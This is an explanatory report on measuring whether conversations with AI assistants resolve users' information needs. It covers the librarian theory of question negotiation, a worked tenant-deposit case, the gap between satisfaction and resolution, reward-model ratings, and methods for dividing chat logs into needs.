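# Measuring whether a conversation resolved the user's information need

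## Information needs, turns and conversations

An information need is the gap in a person's knowledge that leads them to ask a question. People now take many such questions to AI assistants like ChatGPT and Gemini, which answer in ordinary language and let the user ask follow-up questions. In a September 2025 poll of 4,189 UK adults by the consumer group Which?, more than half used AI to search the web, and just over one in ten always or often relied on it for legal advice (Laughlin, *Can you trust AI?*).

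Whether such a person gets what they came for depends on the whole exchange. Much of the feedback that developers collect is about a single reply, which a user or paid rater judges with a thumbs up or down, a score, or a choice between two drafts. Developers use these judgments to train reward models, which score new replies automatically. Measuring resolution means finding out whether the user ended up with information that was correct and sufficient for the purpose behind the request. This requires some idea of what the user needed, and the first message is a poor guide to that, as librarians learned decades before chatbots.

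### The need behind the question

In the 1960s Robert Taylor, who directed the Center for the Information Sciences at Lehigh University, taped interviews with librarians and information specialists who served expert clients. Taylor (1967), in *Question-Negotiation and Information-Seeking in Libraries*, described four levels of question:

- **Q1, the visceral need:** the actual but unexpressed need, which may be no more than a vague dissatisfaction.
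- **Q2, the conscious need:** a description in the person's head of an ill-defined area of indecision. Spoken aloud, it would probably ramble.
- **Q3, the formalized need:** a rational statement of the question in concrete terms.
- **Q4, the compromised need:** the question as the person puts it to the system, recast to fit what the system can deliver, such as a particular book or table.

The levels have no sharp boundaries, but strangers at a reference desk tend to start at Q4. Taylor called it a truism that "inquirers seldom ask at first for what they want". One person asked for a directory address and turned out to need a search on molds. Another wanted to check whether a certain place existed, which led to a search on rat repellents. A good librarian worked backwards from Q4 to Q3, and sometimes to Q2, before searching. Most of the people Taylor interviewed thought the critical step was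 finding out why the person wanted the information, since people who cannot define what they want can often explain what it is for.

Taylor wrote that no quantitative data on the process existed. His four levels organize a librarian's working knowledge and are not a measured psychological sequence.

Belkin, Oddy and Brooks (1982), in *ASK for Information Retrieval*, later proposed a reason why people cannot simply ask better questions. They argued that an information need arises from an "anomalous state of knowledge", or ASK. The user recognizes that something is missing or does not fit in what they know about a topic, but generally cannot specify what would put it right. Search systems of the time worked on the best-match principle, returning the text that most resembled the request. But there is little reason to expect a document to resemble a request, since the document sets out what its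 author knows and the request comes from what the user does not know. In their design study, they collected problem statements from 35 users and judged best-match retrieval appropriate for two of them. They described this judgment as intuitive, so the figure is suggestive at most.

In their account, a person needs information to deal with some problem, and whether the gap has closed depends on that problem. Each exchange with the system is also likely to change both what the user lacks and how they see the problem. Taylor had already criticized research for treating an inquiry, and the relevance of its answer, as a single event.

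A chat window accepts long and muddled messages, so a user could in principle start closer to Q2 than a library catalogue allowed, but people still leave things out. In *PersonaCUABench*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) gave 74 web tasks to nine AI agents that operate a browser, first in the benchmark's original wording and then as any of 44 invented users might have phrased them. The average share of requirements the agents met fell from 0.689 to 0.441. Omission explains only part of the fall. In 17.1% of the runs that lost points, the user had never raised any of the lost requirements, while in 59.9% the agent acted on what the user had raised but got something wrong. The agents could ask questions, but only 24% of their 609 questions were about a requirement the user had omitted. A language model played all the users, so the proportions may not hold for people.

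### Turns, conversations and a tenant's deposit

A turn is one user message and the assistant's reply to it. A conversation is all the turns in one thread. Some definitions count turns differently. *Conversational Search* (2020), a report from a Dagstuhl research seminar, cites one in which a conversation is a sequence of utterances that the participants make in turns, so each message is a separate turn. Turn counts from different studies are directly comparable only if the studies use the same convention.

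Who may lead the exchange is more important. *Conversational Information Seeking* (2022) quotes a definition by Radlinski and Craswell in which a conversational search system allows "mixed-initiative" exchange, meaning that either the system or the user can take the next step, for instance by asking a question. It also quotes Trippas, who says the exchange can express, formalize or elicit a need. Taylor's librarians elicited needs at the desk. A conversation may also cover several needs, or only part of one if the user comes back the next week in a new window. Finding the boundaries between needs requires a separate method.

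An invented case shows how much can depend on a question that nobody asks. A tenant has moved out of a flat in Glasgow. The landlord broke the law by not placing the deposit in a protection scheme, and will not return it. The tenant asks an assistant how to recover the deposit but doesn't mention Glasgow, and the assistant doesn't ask where the flat is. In the first turn, the assistant explains the landlord's duty and says that the tenant can claim compensation of one to three times the deposit. In the second, it drafts a letter that gives the landlord 21 days to reply. In the third, the tenant asks how long there is to make a claim, and the assistant says the tenant can go to court up to six years after the landlord broke the rules. The tenant writes "thanks, really clear" and decides to wait for the landlord's response to the letter before making a claim.

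All three replies agree with Citizens Advice's *If your landlord didn't follow deposit rules*, which applies to England. In Scotland, according to mygov.scot's *If your tenancy deposit was not protected*, the claim goes to a tribunal and the tenant must apply during the tenancy or within three months of its end. That time limit applies to the claim for compensation. Shelter Scotland's *Tenancy deposit* describes a separate application to recover the deposit. So the tenant may still get the deposit back but could lose compensation of up to three times its amount.

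The tribunal applies the three-month deadline strictly. In August 2025 the First-tier Tribunal for Scotland (2025) rejected an application from a person whose tenancy had ended on 31 July 2024. The deadline was 31 October 2024, but the application arrived the following August, after a deposit dispute lasting more than a year. The decision cited earlier rulings that the tribunal has no power to accept an application that does not meet the statutory requirements.

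A rater who saw the assistant's three replies one at a time, with no reason to think of Scotland, would probably approve each of them, because they are fluent, address the message, and are true of England. The assistant's mistake was failing to ask where the tenant lives. It would be unfair to blame the tenant for not mentioning it, because someone who does not know that the law differs between England and Scotland has no reason to say which one they live in. That ignorance is part of the anomaly, in Belkin's sense.

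Real assistants have made this kind of mistake. Ryan and Hardie, in *We asked ChatGPT for legal advice*, put six legal questions to four early chatbots and found that the first answers often relied on American law, frequently with no notice of this. For most questions, the researchers had to ask whether any English law applied. In September 2025, experts at Which? reviewed 228 answers from six AI tools, and Laughlin reported that the tools commonly missed differences in rules between UK regions, particularly on legal questions. Assistants have changed a good deal since, and neither test shows how often those of late 2026 make this mistake.

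### Resolution and satisfaction

An information need is resolved when the user has correct information that is sufficient for the purpose that prompted the question. The tenant's six-year deadline is correct for England, but it doesn't resolve the need because the tenant wanted to make a claim in Scotland. A reply that gave the right deadline but left out which body to apply to might be entirely correct and still insufficient. Resolving the need doesn't guarantee success in the underlying problem, since a tenant who knows exactly what to do, and by when, can still lose the case.

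Satisfaction is how content the user is with a reply or conversation, whether or not the need was resolved. Satisfaction and resolution can combine in four ways, any of which could have happened in the tenant's case.

| | Need resolved | Need not resolved |
|---|---|---|
| **User satisfied** | The assistant asks where the flat is and gives the three-month limit. The tenant is pleased and applies in time. | The assistant gives the English six-year limit. The tenant thanks it and waits too long. |
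| **User dissatisfied** | The assistant correctly says that the three months ended last week, so only the deposit itself is still recoverable. The tenant, angry at the news, gives a thumbs down. | The assistant offers general remarks about talking to the landlord. The tenant gives up, annoyed, with no deadline at all. |

Satisfaction is much easier to collect than resolution, but it can stand in for resolution only if the two agree in nearly all conversations. Taylor's librarians already doubted that they do. One described clients who were satisfied even though the librarian knew the search had not gone far enough. Another guessed that only 1% of the engineers and chemists given conflicting figures weighed them up, while others took the first number on the pile.

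Recent studies have measured how often people are satisfied with conversations that failed. In *GAUGE*, Bodhwani, Tran and Wei (2026) had three people rate 150 customer-service conversations between AI agents and simulated customers, without telling them whether the agent had completed the task. Of the conversations the panel rated as satisfying, 57.5% had failed, compared with 57.3% of the whole sample, so the panel's approval did not help predict success. The sample was stratified, so 57% does not estimate how often such agents fail in general, and the raters were onlookers with no flight or refund at stake. The same paper reports a less extreme figure for mathematics tutoring, where 38.7% of the conversations that people rated at least 8 out of 10 were incorrect.

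People who hold the conversation themselves do not seem to be much better at recognizing wrong answers. In *Accuracy and Satisfaction in Multi-Turn LLM Dialogues for NFR Assessment*, Pourghasemi Fatideh, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) asked programmers to use an AI assistant to check whether a medical-records program met requirements drawn from US health-privacy law. The programmers' agreement with the assistant's answers averaged about 3.3 on a four-point scale. Measured against the verdicts of two experts, the assistant's verdicts had an F1 score of 0.381, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalizes both false and missed findings. In one case, the assistant cited code for resetting passwords to address a requirement about creating them, and the participant marked "strongly agree". A small classroom study, *Developing an LLM-Based Feedback System Grounded in Evidence-Centered Design* (2025), had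 a similar result. The 27 physics students who received correct AI feedback rated its correctness at 4.3 out of 5, and the nine who received incorrect feedback rated theirs at 4.0. With only nine people in one group, the study could easily have missed a real difference, though probably not a large one.

This is what we would expect from Belkin's account, since a user who could reliably spot the wrong answer would often not have needed to ask. Users also miss errors that they have the means to catch. In a pilot for *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 21 people each saw one response that contradicted its supporting source and one that broke a requirement stated in their brief. Six noticed the broken requirement, and one noticed the factual error. In the main experiment, half of the 180 participants answered two clarifying questions before they saw a response. Those who did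 reported feeling better understood and more satisfied, spent less time checking, and accepted more responses unchanged, including flawed ones. Clarifying questions alone therefore don't protect the tenant from a wrong answer. If an assistant asked how large the deposit was and then gave the English deadline anyway, the tenant might well be more confident in that answer.

Less research has looked at users who are annoyed despite getting a right answer. In Li and colleagues' experiment, the agents met every requirement in 646 of the runs with an invented persona, but the simulated user still rated 25.9% of those runs 3 or lower out of 5, compared with 9.5% when the request kept the benchmark's wording. Long replies may be one cause of such annoyance. Among the programmers, longer replies were associated with lower satisfaction, and the statistical model did not retain the assistant's correctness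 as a predictor, although that model was based on only 32 dialogues.

Li and colleagues also give a reason to treat the table's column headings with caution. Their simulated users judged 56% of 800 failed action tasks to be done, but only 27% after seeing what had changed on the website. The scoring program had wrongly marked some of those tasks as failures, because the user had asked the agent to stop at a draft and it did. The accuracy of a "not resolved" label therefore depends on how accurately the user's need was stated.

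### Four sources of evidence

Four sources of evidence can help determine which cell a conversation belongs in. Users can say whether they got what they needed, and the tenant would have said yes. Success can also be inferred from what users do, such as rephrasing the question or leaving, and the tenant left after a word of thanks. A human or language model can read the transcript for signs that the assistant met the need, though the word Glasgow never appears in the tenant's transcript. Finally, an evaluator can check the assistant's answer against the law or later events, such as the date the tenant's application reaches the tribunal.

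## What ratings of single replies measure

The tenant from Glasgow could have rated each of the assistant's three replies, and would probably have rated them all well. Reward models learn from ratings like these, so the assistant's training is likely to omit whatever the ratings leave out.

### Thumbs, scores and side-by-side choices

The most familiar rating of a single reply is a thumbs up or thumbs down. Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024), in *Constraining Participation*, examined the feedback buttons in ChatGPT and surveyed 526 users in May 2023. Users could click a thumb under a reply and add a comment. If they asked for a second version of a reply, they could mark it as better, worse or the same. A year later, ChatGPT also sometimes showed users two replies and asked which was better. Of the survey respondents, 76% had used the thumbs, 63% had compared a second version and 29% had written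 a comment. These shares are probably lower among ordinary users, because the researchers had looked for people who gave feedback.

Users could not change a rating after submitting it, even if they later learned something new. For example, if a tenant clicked thumbs up and then heard from the tribunal that their claim was too late, they could not withdraw the rating.

Scores give more detail about how well a reply met the request. In *Multi-domain Conversation Quality Evaluation via User Satisfaction Estimation* (Bodigutla, Polymenakos and Matsoukas, 2019), annotators listened to conversations with Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, and scored each reply from 1 to 5. A 1 meant that the assistant failed to understand the request, a 3 that it met the request partly or explained how to meet it, a 4 that it met the request only after extra turns, and a 5 that it met the request completely and efficiently.

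These annotators could see the whole conversation and were instructed to consider what the user did next, such as rephrasing the request. The scores of three annotators correlated at 0.94, and their average correlated at 0.76 with the scores that users gave the same replies. Under an older scheme, annotators scored the interaction so far at each turn, instead of the latest reply. Agreement between annotators was only 0.20 under that scheme, and correlation with users' scores was 0.32. The annotators often could not agree on where one goal ended and the next began. Scoring a single reply avoids this problem, which helps explain why the practice is so common.

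Side-by-side choices avoid the need for a scale. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown* (2025), a public ranking of language models, collects them during real chats. The chat application sometimes offers the user a comparison, which the user can skip before seeing any replies. Users who accept see two replies to their latest message, one from the model they were already using and one from a rival, without the models' names. They choose "left preferred", "right preferred", "both good" or "both bad". The conversation then continues from the preferred reply, or from the current model's reply if the user preferred neither. The user has a real purpose, which is a big advantage over paying strangers to judge replies to other people's questions. But the comparison doesn't show how the conversation would have gone after the losing reply.

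### Fitting a reward model

To turn choices into scores, developers commonly use the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each option a number r, and the gap between two numbers determines how often people should prefer one option to the other:

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The two options are equally likely to win when the gap is 0. The better one should win about 73% of the time when the gap is 1, and about 88% when it is 2.

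Scale AI uses the formula to rank models, so each model has a single r. In a reward model, r comes from a neural network, usually a language model adapted to output one number. The network takes in the conversation so far and a candidate reply. For each comparison in the training data, it scores the reply that the rater chose and the one that the rater rejected, and training adjusts the network to reduce the loss:

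loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

The loss is about 0.31 if the network scores the chosen reply 1 point higher than the other, and about 1.31 if it scores it 1 point lower. After training on many thousands of comparisons, the network can score replies that no person has seen. The developer can then generate several replies and keep the one with the highest score, or train the assistant to produce replies that score well. A network can also learn to predict thumbs or 1-to-5 scores directly, as Bodigutla and colleagues did with their Alexa scores. According to Cooper and Zafiroglu, OpenAI used reports of false statements from ChatGPT's feedback buttons, together with other comparisons, to train reward models that made GPT-4 less prone to inventing facts than GPT-3.5.

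The formula uses only the gap between the two replies' scores, so adding the same amount to both changes nothing. Raters compare replies to the same message, so their choices never establish how a reply in one turn compares with a reply in another. A developer who averages reward scores over a conversation to measure resolution is therefore relying on a common scale across turns that the raters' choices did not determine.

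The formula also records only which reply was better, not whether either was good enough. Scale AI enters a tie as half a win for each side, so "both good" and "both bad" have the same effect on the ranking. Two replies that both give the tenant the English deadline could produce a tie or a clear win for the better written one.

Style affects which reply wins. In the Showdown data, replies that were 2,000 tokens (word fragments) shorter than their rival won 20% of the time, and those 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. Scale can adjust for this by adding differences in length, formatting and loading time to the formula. Adjusting for length alone moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from first place to fourth in September 2025. It is hard to know how much to adjust, because a longer reply may win by containing something the user needed, and the reason can't be inferred from the choice alone.

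### What the rater cannot know

A person rating a reply as it arrives has not seen the later turns. This is especially a problem for clarifying questions, because their value depends on what the assistant does with the user's answer. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, point out that annotators normally rank candidate replies after reading only the conversation up to that point. They suspect that this leads annotators to prefer a complete answer that guesses what the user meant over a clarifying question.

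The rater often doesn't know whether the answer is true, either, as with the programmers and physics students in the previous section.

Raters other than the user also have to guess the purpose of the request. In *Towards Better Understanding of User Satisfaction in Open-Domain Conversational Search*, Chu, Ai and colleagues (2022) compared outside raters' judgments with users' own. They recruited 51 people at a university to bring their own questions to a simulated search assistant, played by another participant who looked things up. After each of the 1,131 conversations, the user rated every turn and then the whole conversation on a five-grade scale. Outside raters then did the same for conversations from this collection. Their middle rating matched the user's exactly for 39% of turns and 33% of conversations. Much of the disagreement was over whether something was satisfactory or highly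 satisfactory, and merging those two grades raised the figures to 68% and 62%.

The researchers examined 33 conversations where the ratings differed by at least two grades. The users usually gave the lower rating, and their most common stated reason was that a reply was too short to contain enough useful information. An outsider can see that a reply is on topic but doesn't know how much information the user needed.

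Someone who rates replies during a live chat knows the purpose of the conversation but not what happens next. An annotator who reads the finished transcript can see what happened next but doesn't know the purpose. Neither can reliably judge whether an answer is correct without checking it.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer has to choose between two policies for how an assistant responds to the same requests. Policy A answers at once, while policy B asks a clarifying question first and answers in the next turn. Raters score every reply from 0 to 1, and the developer later finds out how many needs each policy resolved. All the numbers are invented.

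| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| First reply | Answer, 0.8 | Question, 0.5 |
| Second reply | None | Answer, 0.9 |
| Mean rating per turn | 0.8 | (0.5 + 0.9) / 2 = 0.7 |
| Needs resolved | 50% | 80% |

A has the higher mean rating, but if 1,000 people bring a need to the assistant, choosing A leaves 300 more of them with that need unresolved.

Collecting more ratings would not fix the error, because the calculation doesn't include the resolution rate. B would still lose if it resolved every need. It can win only if raters score its question above 0.7, which would bring the average of the two replies above 0.8.

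Changing the arithmetic does not solve the problem. Adding up the ratings correctly ranks B above A, by 1.4 to 0.8, but it rewards an assistant for dragging out the conversation. An assistant that asked three pointless questions rated 0.5 each and then gave A's answer would score 2.3. Counting only the final reply also favours B, by 0.9 to 0.8, but ignores any harm done earlier. Dividing the number of resolved needs by the number of turns favours A, by 0.5 to 0.4, because it penalises an extra message from the user as much as a failure.

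Choosing replies one at a time is no better. If the assistant generates an answer and a question and keeps the higher-scoring one, it keeps the answer, which scores 0.8 to the question's 0.5. The conversation then never reaches the second turn, where B would have scored 0.9.

Zhang and colleagues only suspect that people mark questions down this much, and there is some evidence against it. In one sample dialogue from Amazon's research, annotators gave 5 out of 5 when the assistant asked what time a cab should come. In the experiment with clarifying questions described earlier, people who answered them reported being more satisfied. However, those people had seen where the questions led, and anyone can tell that a cab needs a pick-up time. It is much less obvious that the answer to a question about a deposit depends on the country. The example would fail if raters recognized useful questions,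 but the tenant's case suggests that they often could not.

To fix this, Zhang and colleagues tested postponing the judgment until the next answer. They used factual questions with several possible readings, each with its own correct answer, and created a simulated user for each reading. When the assistant asked a clarifying question, each simulated user replied and the assistant then answered. The clarifying question's score was the share of users who got the answer they wanted. They scored direct answers the same way and let them win ties, so that the assistant would not learn to ask needlessly. Under this scheme, policy B's question would score 0.8 and policy A's answer 0.5, so the label would favour B.

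Training three small language models on these labels improved F1, which here measures how well the assistant's answers cover the correct ones, by 4–5% over standard labels. The improvement is modest, but the comparison isolates the effect of waiting one more turn before labelling. Developers can extend the idea to reward models that score whole conversations. Unlike many real users, the simulated users knew exactly which answer they wanted, and the questions had answers of only a few words.

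### From turn ratings to a rating of the whole

Average turn ratings might still be good enough in practice if conversations with high turn ratings mostly ended well. Several research groups have collected ratings of both single turns and whole conversations, so this can be checked, although the whole-conversation ratings measure satisfaction and not resolution.

In their 2019 study, Bodigutla and colleagues asked ten people to pursue 40 goals with Alexa and rate each conversation from 1 to 5, which produced 1,042 ratings. They trained models to predict these ratings from features such as the length of the conversation and the speech recognizer's confidence. The average predicted turn rating was the most important feature in their best model, and adding it raised the model's accuracy at separating satisfying from unsatisfying conversations from 68% to 79%. However, the test set held only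 about 100 conversations, and the margins of error overlap. The correlation between predicted and actual ratings rose only from 0.58 to 0.60. Turn ratings therefore help predict how users rate a whole conversation, but even with them the model explains only roughly a third of the variation in users' ratings.

Two sample dialogues show how an average of reply ratings can mislead. *Joint Turn and Dialogue level User Satisfaction Estimation on Multi-Domain Conversations* (Bodigutla, Tiwari and colleagues, 2020) gives the first, in which a user asks for a cab to work. The assistant asks for a time, then asks the user to confirm a $50 booking. The user says no and cancels the ride, but the assistant confirms the booking and charges the card. The three replies score 5, 5 and 1, an average of 3.7, while the whole conversation scores 1. In the second dialogue, which is not a real conversation with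 a live system, the user tries to book a restaurant table but fails. The replies average 3.6, and the whole conversation scores 4. The overall ratings differ by three points, even though the averages are almost the same and neither user got what they asked for.

The outcome also depends on whose ratings are averaged. Chu and colleagues tried to predict which of two conversations the same user had found satisfying. The average of the user's own turn ratings gave the right answer 87% of the time, compared with 67% for the average of outside raters' turn ratings and 50% for guessing. The 87% is probably too high. Users rated every turn immediately before rating the whole conversation, and the researchers acknowledge that users may have based the overall rating on their turn ratings.

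*User Response and Sentiment Prediction for Automatic Dialogue Evaluation* (2021) found a different pattern in spoken conversations, where average turn ratings tracked outsiders' overall ratings reasonably well, but not those of the users themselves. One explanation it offers is that outsiders could reread the dialogue, while users had to rely on memory.

A relevant reply predicts a satisfactory conversation better than an irrelevant reply predicts an unsatisfactory one. In *Understanding User Satisfaction with Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke, 2022), crowdworkers rated three replies in each of 40 conversations about film recommendations, then rated the whole conversation. When a reply was relevant, the conversation was satisfactory overall 96% of the time. When a reply was irrelevant, the conversation was still satisfactory 43% of the time, since the recommender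 could make up for it later. Ratings of single replies explained 58% of the variation in overall impressions, while ratings of the whole conversation on points such as task completion explained 83%. The workers gave those whole-conversation ratings at the same time as their overall impression, which would raise the 83% figure.

Averaging ratings of single replies worked well in at least one case. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026), a language model scored the safety of each exchange in mental-health conversations, seeing only the user's message and the chatbot's reply. The average of these scores closely tracked scores for the full conversations. This is plausible for safety, because a reply that encourages self-harm is usually recognizable by itself. But noticing that a reply gives the correct deadline for the wrong country usually requires the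 rest of the conversation, so the result gives little reason to expect averaging to work as well for resolution.

### The last, first and worst turns

If a plain average is too crude, perhaps some turns should count for more. People's overall judgments can lean towards what they met first (the primacy effect) or last (the recency effect). The recency effect tends to be stronger when people judge straight away.

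*Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem* (Smith, Hsu and colleagues, 2022) had crowdworkers exchange six messages each with a chatbot, mark each reply as it came, and rate the chatbot out of 5 at the end. Marks for later replies generally predicted the final rating better, a sign of recency. The workers were making getting-to-know-you conversation and didn't need any information, but Siro and colleagues found a similar pattern in film recommendations, where a successful suggestion in the final turn carried more weight than earlier turns. About 11% of the workers' comments gave success at the end as a reason for their rating.

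Chu and colleagues found the reverse. Their predictions improved slightly when they gave more weight to early turns, from 66.5% to 68.0% when they averaged the outside raters' scores. *Enjoy Your Talk* (2026), a benchmark for long conversations, also tests a scoring scheme based on the view that early turns affect perceived quality most.

In *Interaction Dynamics as a Reward Signal for LLMs*, Gooding and Grefenstette (2025) analysed about 2,100 conversations with an AI assistant, each with one satisfaction rating from the user. The effect of a poor start depended on whether the assistant recovered, and a good start followed by a breakdown formed a separate pattern. They measured how each conversation developed, such as how far it drifted from the user's goal and how often the assistant repeated itself. A model that used only these measurements picked the more satisfying of two conversations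 68% of the time. A language model that read the transcript did so 70% of the time, and the two combined were right 80% of the time. The way a conversation develops therefore seems to contain information about satisfaction that a reader of the full text can miss.

There is little evidence that the worst turn generally decides how users rate a conversation, though the cab booking suggests it might. The 2020 model by Bodigutla and colleagues learned how much weight to give each turn, and it gave failed turns more. But in their 12-turn example, the weights range only from 0.073 to 0.090, when equal weights would be 0.083. The model's predictions correlated with users' ratings at 0.70, compared with 0.66 for a version with the same features but no weighting of turns. That difference is within the margin of error.

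Other results favour scoring a session by its best turn. *Meta-evaluation of Conversational Search Evaluation Metrics* (2021) compared several formulas for scoring a whole session. The formula that counted only the most relevant answer did best, but every formula agreed with the satisfaction ratings less than 60% of the time.

The type of task may explain some of this disagreement. Someone searching for a fact can ignore four useless replies if the fifth has the answer, but someone booking a cab cannot ignore an unwanted charge. Whether anyone corrects an error matters more for resolution than where the error occurs. If the assistant gives the English deadline and then corrects it to the Scottish one, the tenant can still apply in time, but may not if the assistant gives the Scottish deadline first and then replaces it with the English one. Fixed weights, whether they favour the start, the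 end or the worst point, cannot distinguish a correction from a new mistake, because that depends on what the replies say.

### What turn ratings are good for

Turn ratings do have advantages over a rating of the whole conversation, mainly that they show where things went wrong. *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (2026) points out that a single score for a conversation cannot identify which reply caused the dissatisfaction, and that it can hide the effect of a few decisive turns. From the cab conversation's score of 1 out of 5, a developer can learn only that it failed, but the turn ratings identify the reply that ignored the cancellation.

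Ratings of single replies can also be better at revealing differences between assistants. Smith and colleagues compared a chatbot trained on dialogue with a version without that training. When people chose between the two reply by reply during a chat, they preferred the trained chatbot in 93% of conversations. When people read two finished conversations and chose between them, they preferred it 70% of the time. But no method was best in every comparison. For a large and a small version of the same chatbot, choices made reply by reply favoured the large version 49% of the time, no better than chance, while ratings at the end of the chat favoured it 60% of the time.

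Rating every turn also yields more labels than rating each conversation. The 2020 Alexa data contain 3,129 conversations and 20,167 turns, more than six times as many. But *The Autocorrelation Blind Spot* (2026) warns that turns in the same conversation tend to resemble each other, and that analysts who treat them as independent will be too confident in their results. A standard formula from survey statistics estimates the effect. If each conversation has m turns, and any two ratings from the same conversation correlate at ρ, then n ratings are worth about n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. With 100 conversations of nine turns each and a correlation of 0.5, the 900 ratings are worth about 180. An evaluator can avoid the error by comparing conversations instead of pooled turns, or by using a statistical model that allows for the dependence.

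Whether a rater can locate a fault also depends on when they rate the replies. A rater who sees the first reply to the tenant as it arrives has no reason to mark it down. Someone who knows that the flat was in Glasgow, and that the application reached the tribunal too late, could go back and mark the faulty turn.

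## Marking off one need and deciding what would resolve it

A chat log lists messages with their times and user identifiers. Before calculating what share of needs an assistant resolved, evaluators have to decide which messages belong to the same need and what would count as resolving it.

Research on search engines offers a useful test for grouping messages. In *Beyond the Session Timeout*, Jones and Klinkner (2008) had annotators sort three days of searches by 312 Yahoo users into "goals", each a single information need, and group related goals into "missions". Two queries belonged to the same goal if they had the same criteria for success. By this test, the tenant from Glasgow has two goals, recovering the deposit and claiming compensation, because an assistant could be right about one and wrong about the other. Both goals belong to one mission.

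### Dividing a log by time

The easiest method is to start a new unit whenever the user has been inactive for a fixed time, usually 30 minutes. *User Session Identification Based on Strong Regularities in Inter-activity Time* (Halfaker, Keyes and colleagues, 2014) traces this figure to a 1995 study of web browsing, in which the average gap between actions was 9.3 minutes. That study set its cutoff 1.5 standard deviations above the average, at 25.5 minutes, and later researchers rounded it up to 30.

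Halfaker and colleagues examined the gaps between actions on several websites and in an online game. The gaps generally formed two clusters, one around a minute and one around a day, so the researchers recommended a cutoff of about an hour for most purposes. But the best cutoff varied with the activity, from 14 minutes for gaps between games to 335 minutes for gaps between questions on a programming site. These cutoffs also identify periods of activity rather than individual needs.

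Jones and Klinkner measured how well timeouts identify needs. A 30-minute timeout would split 15% of goals. When judging whether the second of two consecutive queries began a new goal, it was right 66.5% of the time, compared with 54.2% for never marking a boundary. The best cutoff, just under five minutes, reached only 71.2%. In one user's log, a new goal began three seconds after the previous query, while two queries about the same nature reserve were almost eight minutes apart. A model that also compared the queries' wording and search results was right 93% of the time, or 87% when the many exact repeats, which are easy to classify, were excluded.

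Timeouts have an extra problem in chat, where people stop to read long replies or try out advice. *ShareChat* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) contains 142,808 conversations that users of five assistants shared publicly. ChatGPT users took 26 minutes on average to send their next message, even after the researchers removed the longest 1% of gaps. That average includes some very long pauses, so a 30-minute rule would split some threads. In *The New Shape of Search*, Iannelli and Ai (2026) apply that rule to combined records of browsing and assistant use, and acknowledge that it can split one assistant thread or merge several.

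Timing is even less informative when an AI agent does the searching, because agents can send many queries at once. *Agentic Search in the Wild* (2026) therefore groups queries only if they are related in meaning and no more than ten minutes apart.

### Dividing it by topic

A topic-change detector compares each message with the ones before it. *TRACE* (2026), a system for diagnosing failed conversations, converts messages into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and treats a similarity below about 0.6 as a change of topic. It also looks for phrases such as "another question" and keeps quick clarifications with the question they follow.

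The accuracy of these detectors varies widely across collections of dialogues. *CobSeg* (2026) reports that one trained detector had an F1 score of 94.3 out of 100 for finding boundaries in one collection and 44.9 in another. *When F1 Fails* (2025) argues that such differences often arise because annotators divided some collections more finely than others. Adjusting a detector's sensitivity does not settle how finely to divide a conversation. In *Beyond Memory Construction* (2026), a more sensitive setting matched the annotators' boundaries better but produced too many segments, while a less sensitive one came closer to the right number but misplaced more boundaries.

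Even a perfect topic detector would not necessarily find needs. *Behavior Driven Topic Transition for Search Task Identification* points out that grouping queries by topic splits the planning of a single trip into several tasks. Grouping by topic can also combine separate needs. The tenant's questions about the deposit and the compensation would probably count as one topic, although they have different criteria for success.

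### Dividing it by goal

A language model can look for goals directly. *Mind the Goal* (Piskala, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Amazon evaluated an assistant that answers employees' questions about matters such as leave and expenses. Three language models read each conversation and decide, for every turn, whether it starts a new goal and whether the reply succeeded. The majority decides, and human experts settle cases where all three disagree. When experts labelled conversations themselves, they disagreed with the models about goal boundaries or the quality of a turn in 13% of conversations. The method assumes that each goal occupies consecutive turns, so it cannot handle a user who leaves a question and comes back to it. In Jones and Klinkner's search data, users interleaved or revisited 16% of goals.

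Yan and colleagues instead had a model list the user's intentions and then judge each one against the whole conversation, so a need can span separate turns. Annotators checked 133 of the listed intentions and judged 96% correct, but that figure does not account for intentions the model missed. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) takes a simpler approach and asks a model to identify one main task per conversation. This avoids drawing boundaries between needs but leaves any smaller second need out of the results.

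All these methods require deciding when a follow-up becomes a new need. *ThoughtTrace* (Jin, Li et al., 2026) classified user messages in 2,155 conversations. About 25% were first requests, 12.5% were completely new requests, and 57% extended or deepened an earlier task. If only completely new requests start another need, the average conversation contains about 1.5 needs. If every extension does too, the average is about 3.8. Participants were paid to complete tasks of their own choice in ten-minute periods, so the averages may differ in ordinary conversations, but the uncertainty about follow-ups would remain.

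### Linking threads when the user returns

People also come back to the same matter in a new thread. For *Learning to Extract Cross-Session Search Tasks*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2013) had editors group five days of Bing queries into tasks. One user searched for "sas shoes", then looked up a discount retailer and a coupon for it the next day. These queries share few words, but the editors recognized them as one shopping task.

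Of the tasks with more than one query, 57% crossed a 30-minute session boundary, and such tasks lasted over eight hours on average. Most tasks had only one query, however, so only about 13% of all tasks crossed a boundary. That share may be too high for users in general, because the researchers excluded anyone with fewer than two sessions.

Their software linked each query to the most similar earlier one, or started a new task if nothing was similar enough. About 93% of the pairs it grouped were also grouped by the editors, and it found about 93% of the pairs that the editors had grouped. But it scored only 0.59 out of 1 for reproducing whole tasks. One reason this score can be so much lower is that a single wrong link can merge two tasks. The editors did not fully agree with each other. Their kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and has a maximum of 1, was between 0.68 and 0.77.

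An evaluator could link chat threads in a similar way if the log identifies users across threads, but would have to decide how far back to look. *Learning Recommendations from User Actions in the Item-poor Insurance Domain* (2022) estimated a ten-day limit for an insurance website from the gaps between customers' visits. That would be too short for the tenant, whose letter gives the landlord 21 days to reply. A return may mean that the first answer failed or that the user has reached the next step.

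### How the count changes the result

Suppose an evaluator correctly identifies 140 needs in a log of 100 threads, and the assistant resolved 84 of them. The resolution rate by need is 84 / 140 = 60%. The rate by thread depends on how the needs are distributed across threads and on whether a thread counts as a success when one need is resolved or only when all of them are. The table gives an invented distribution in which the assistant resolves 60% of needs in threads of every size.

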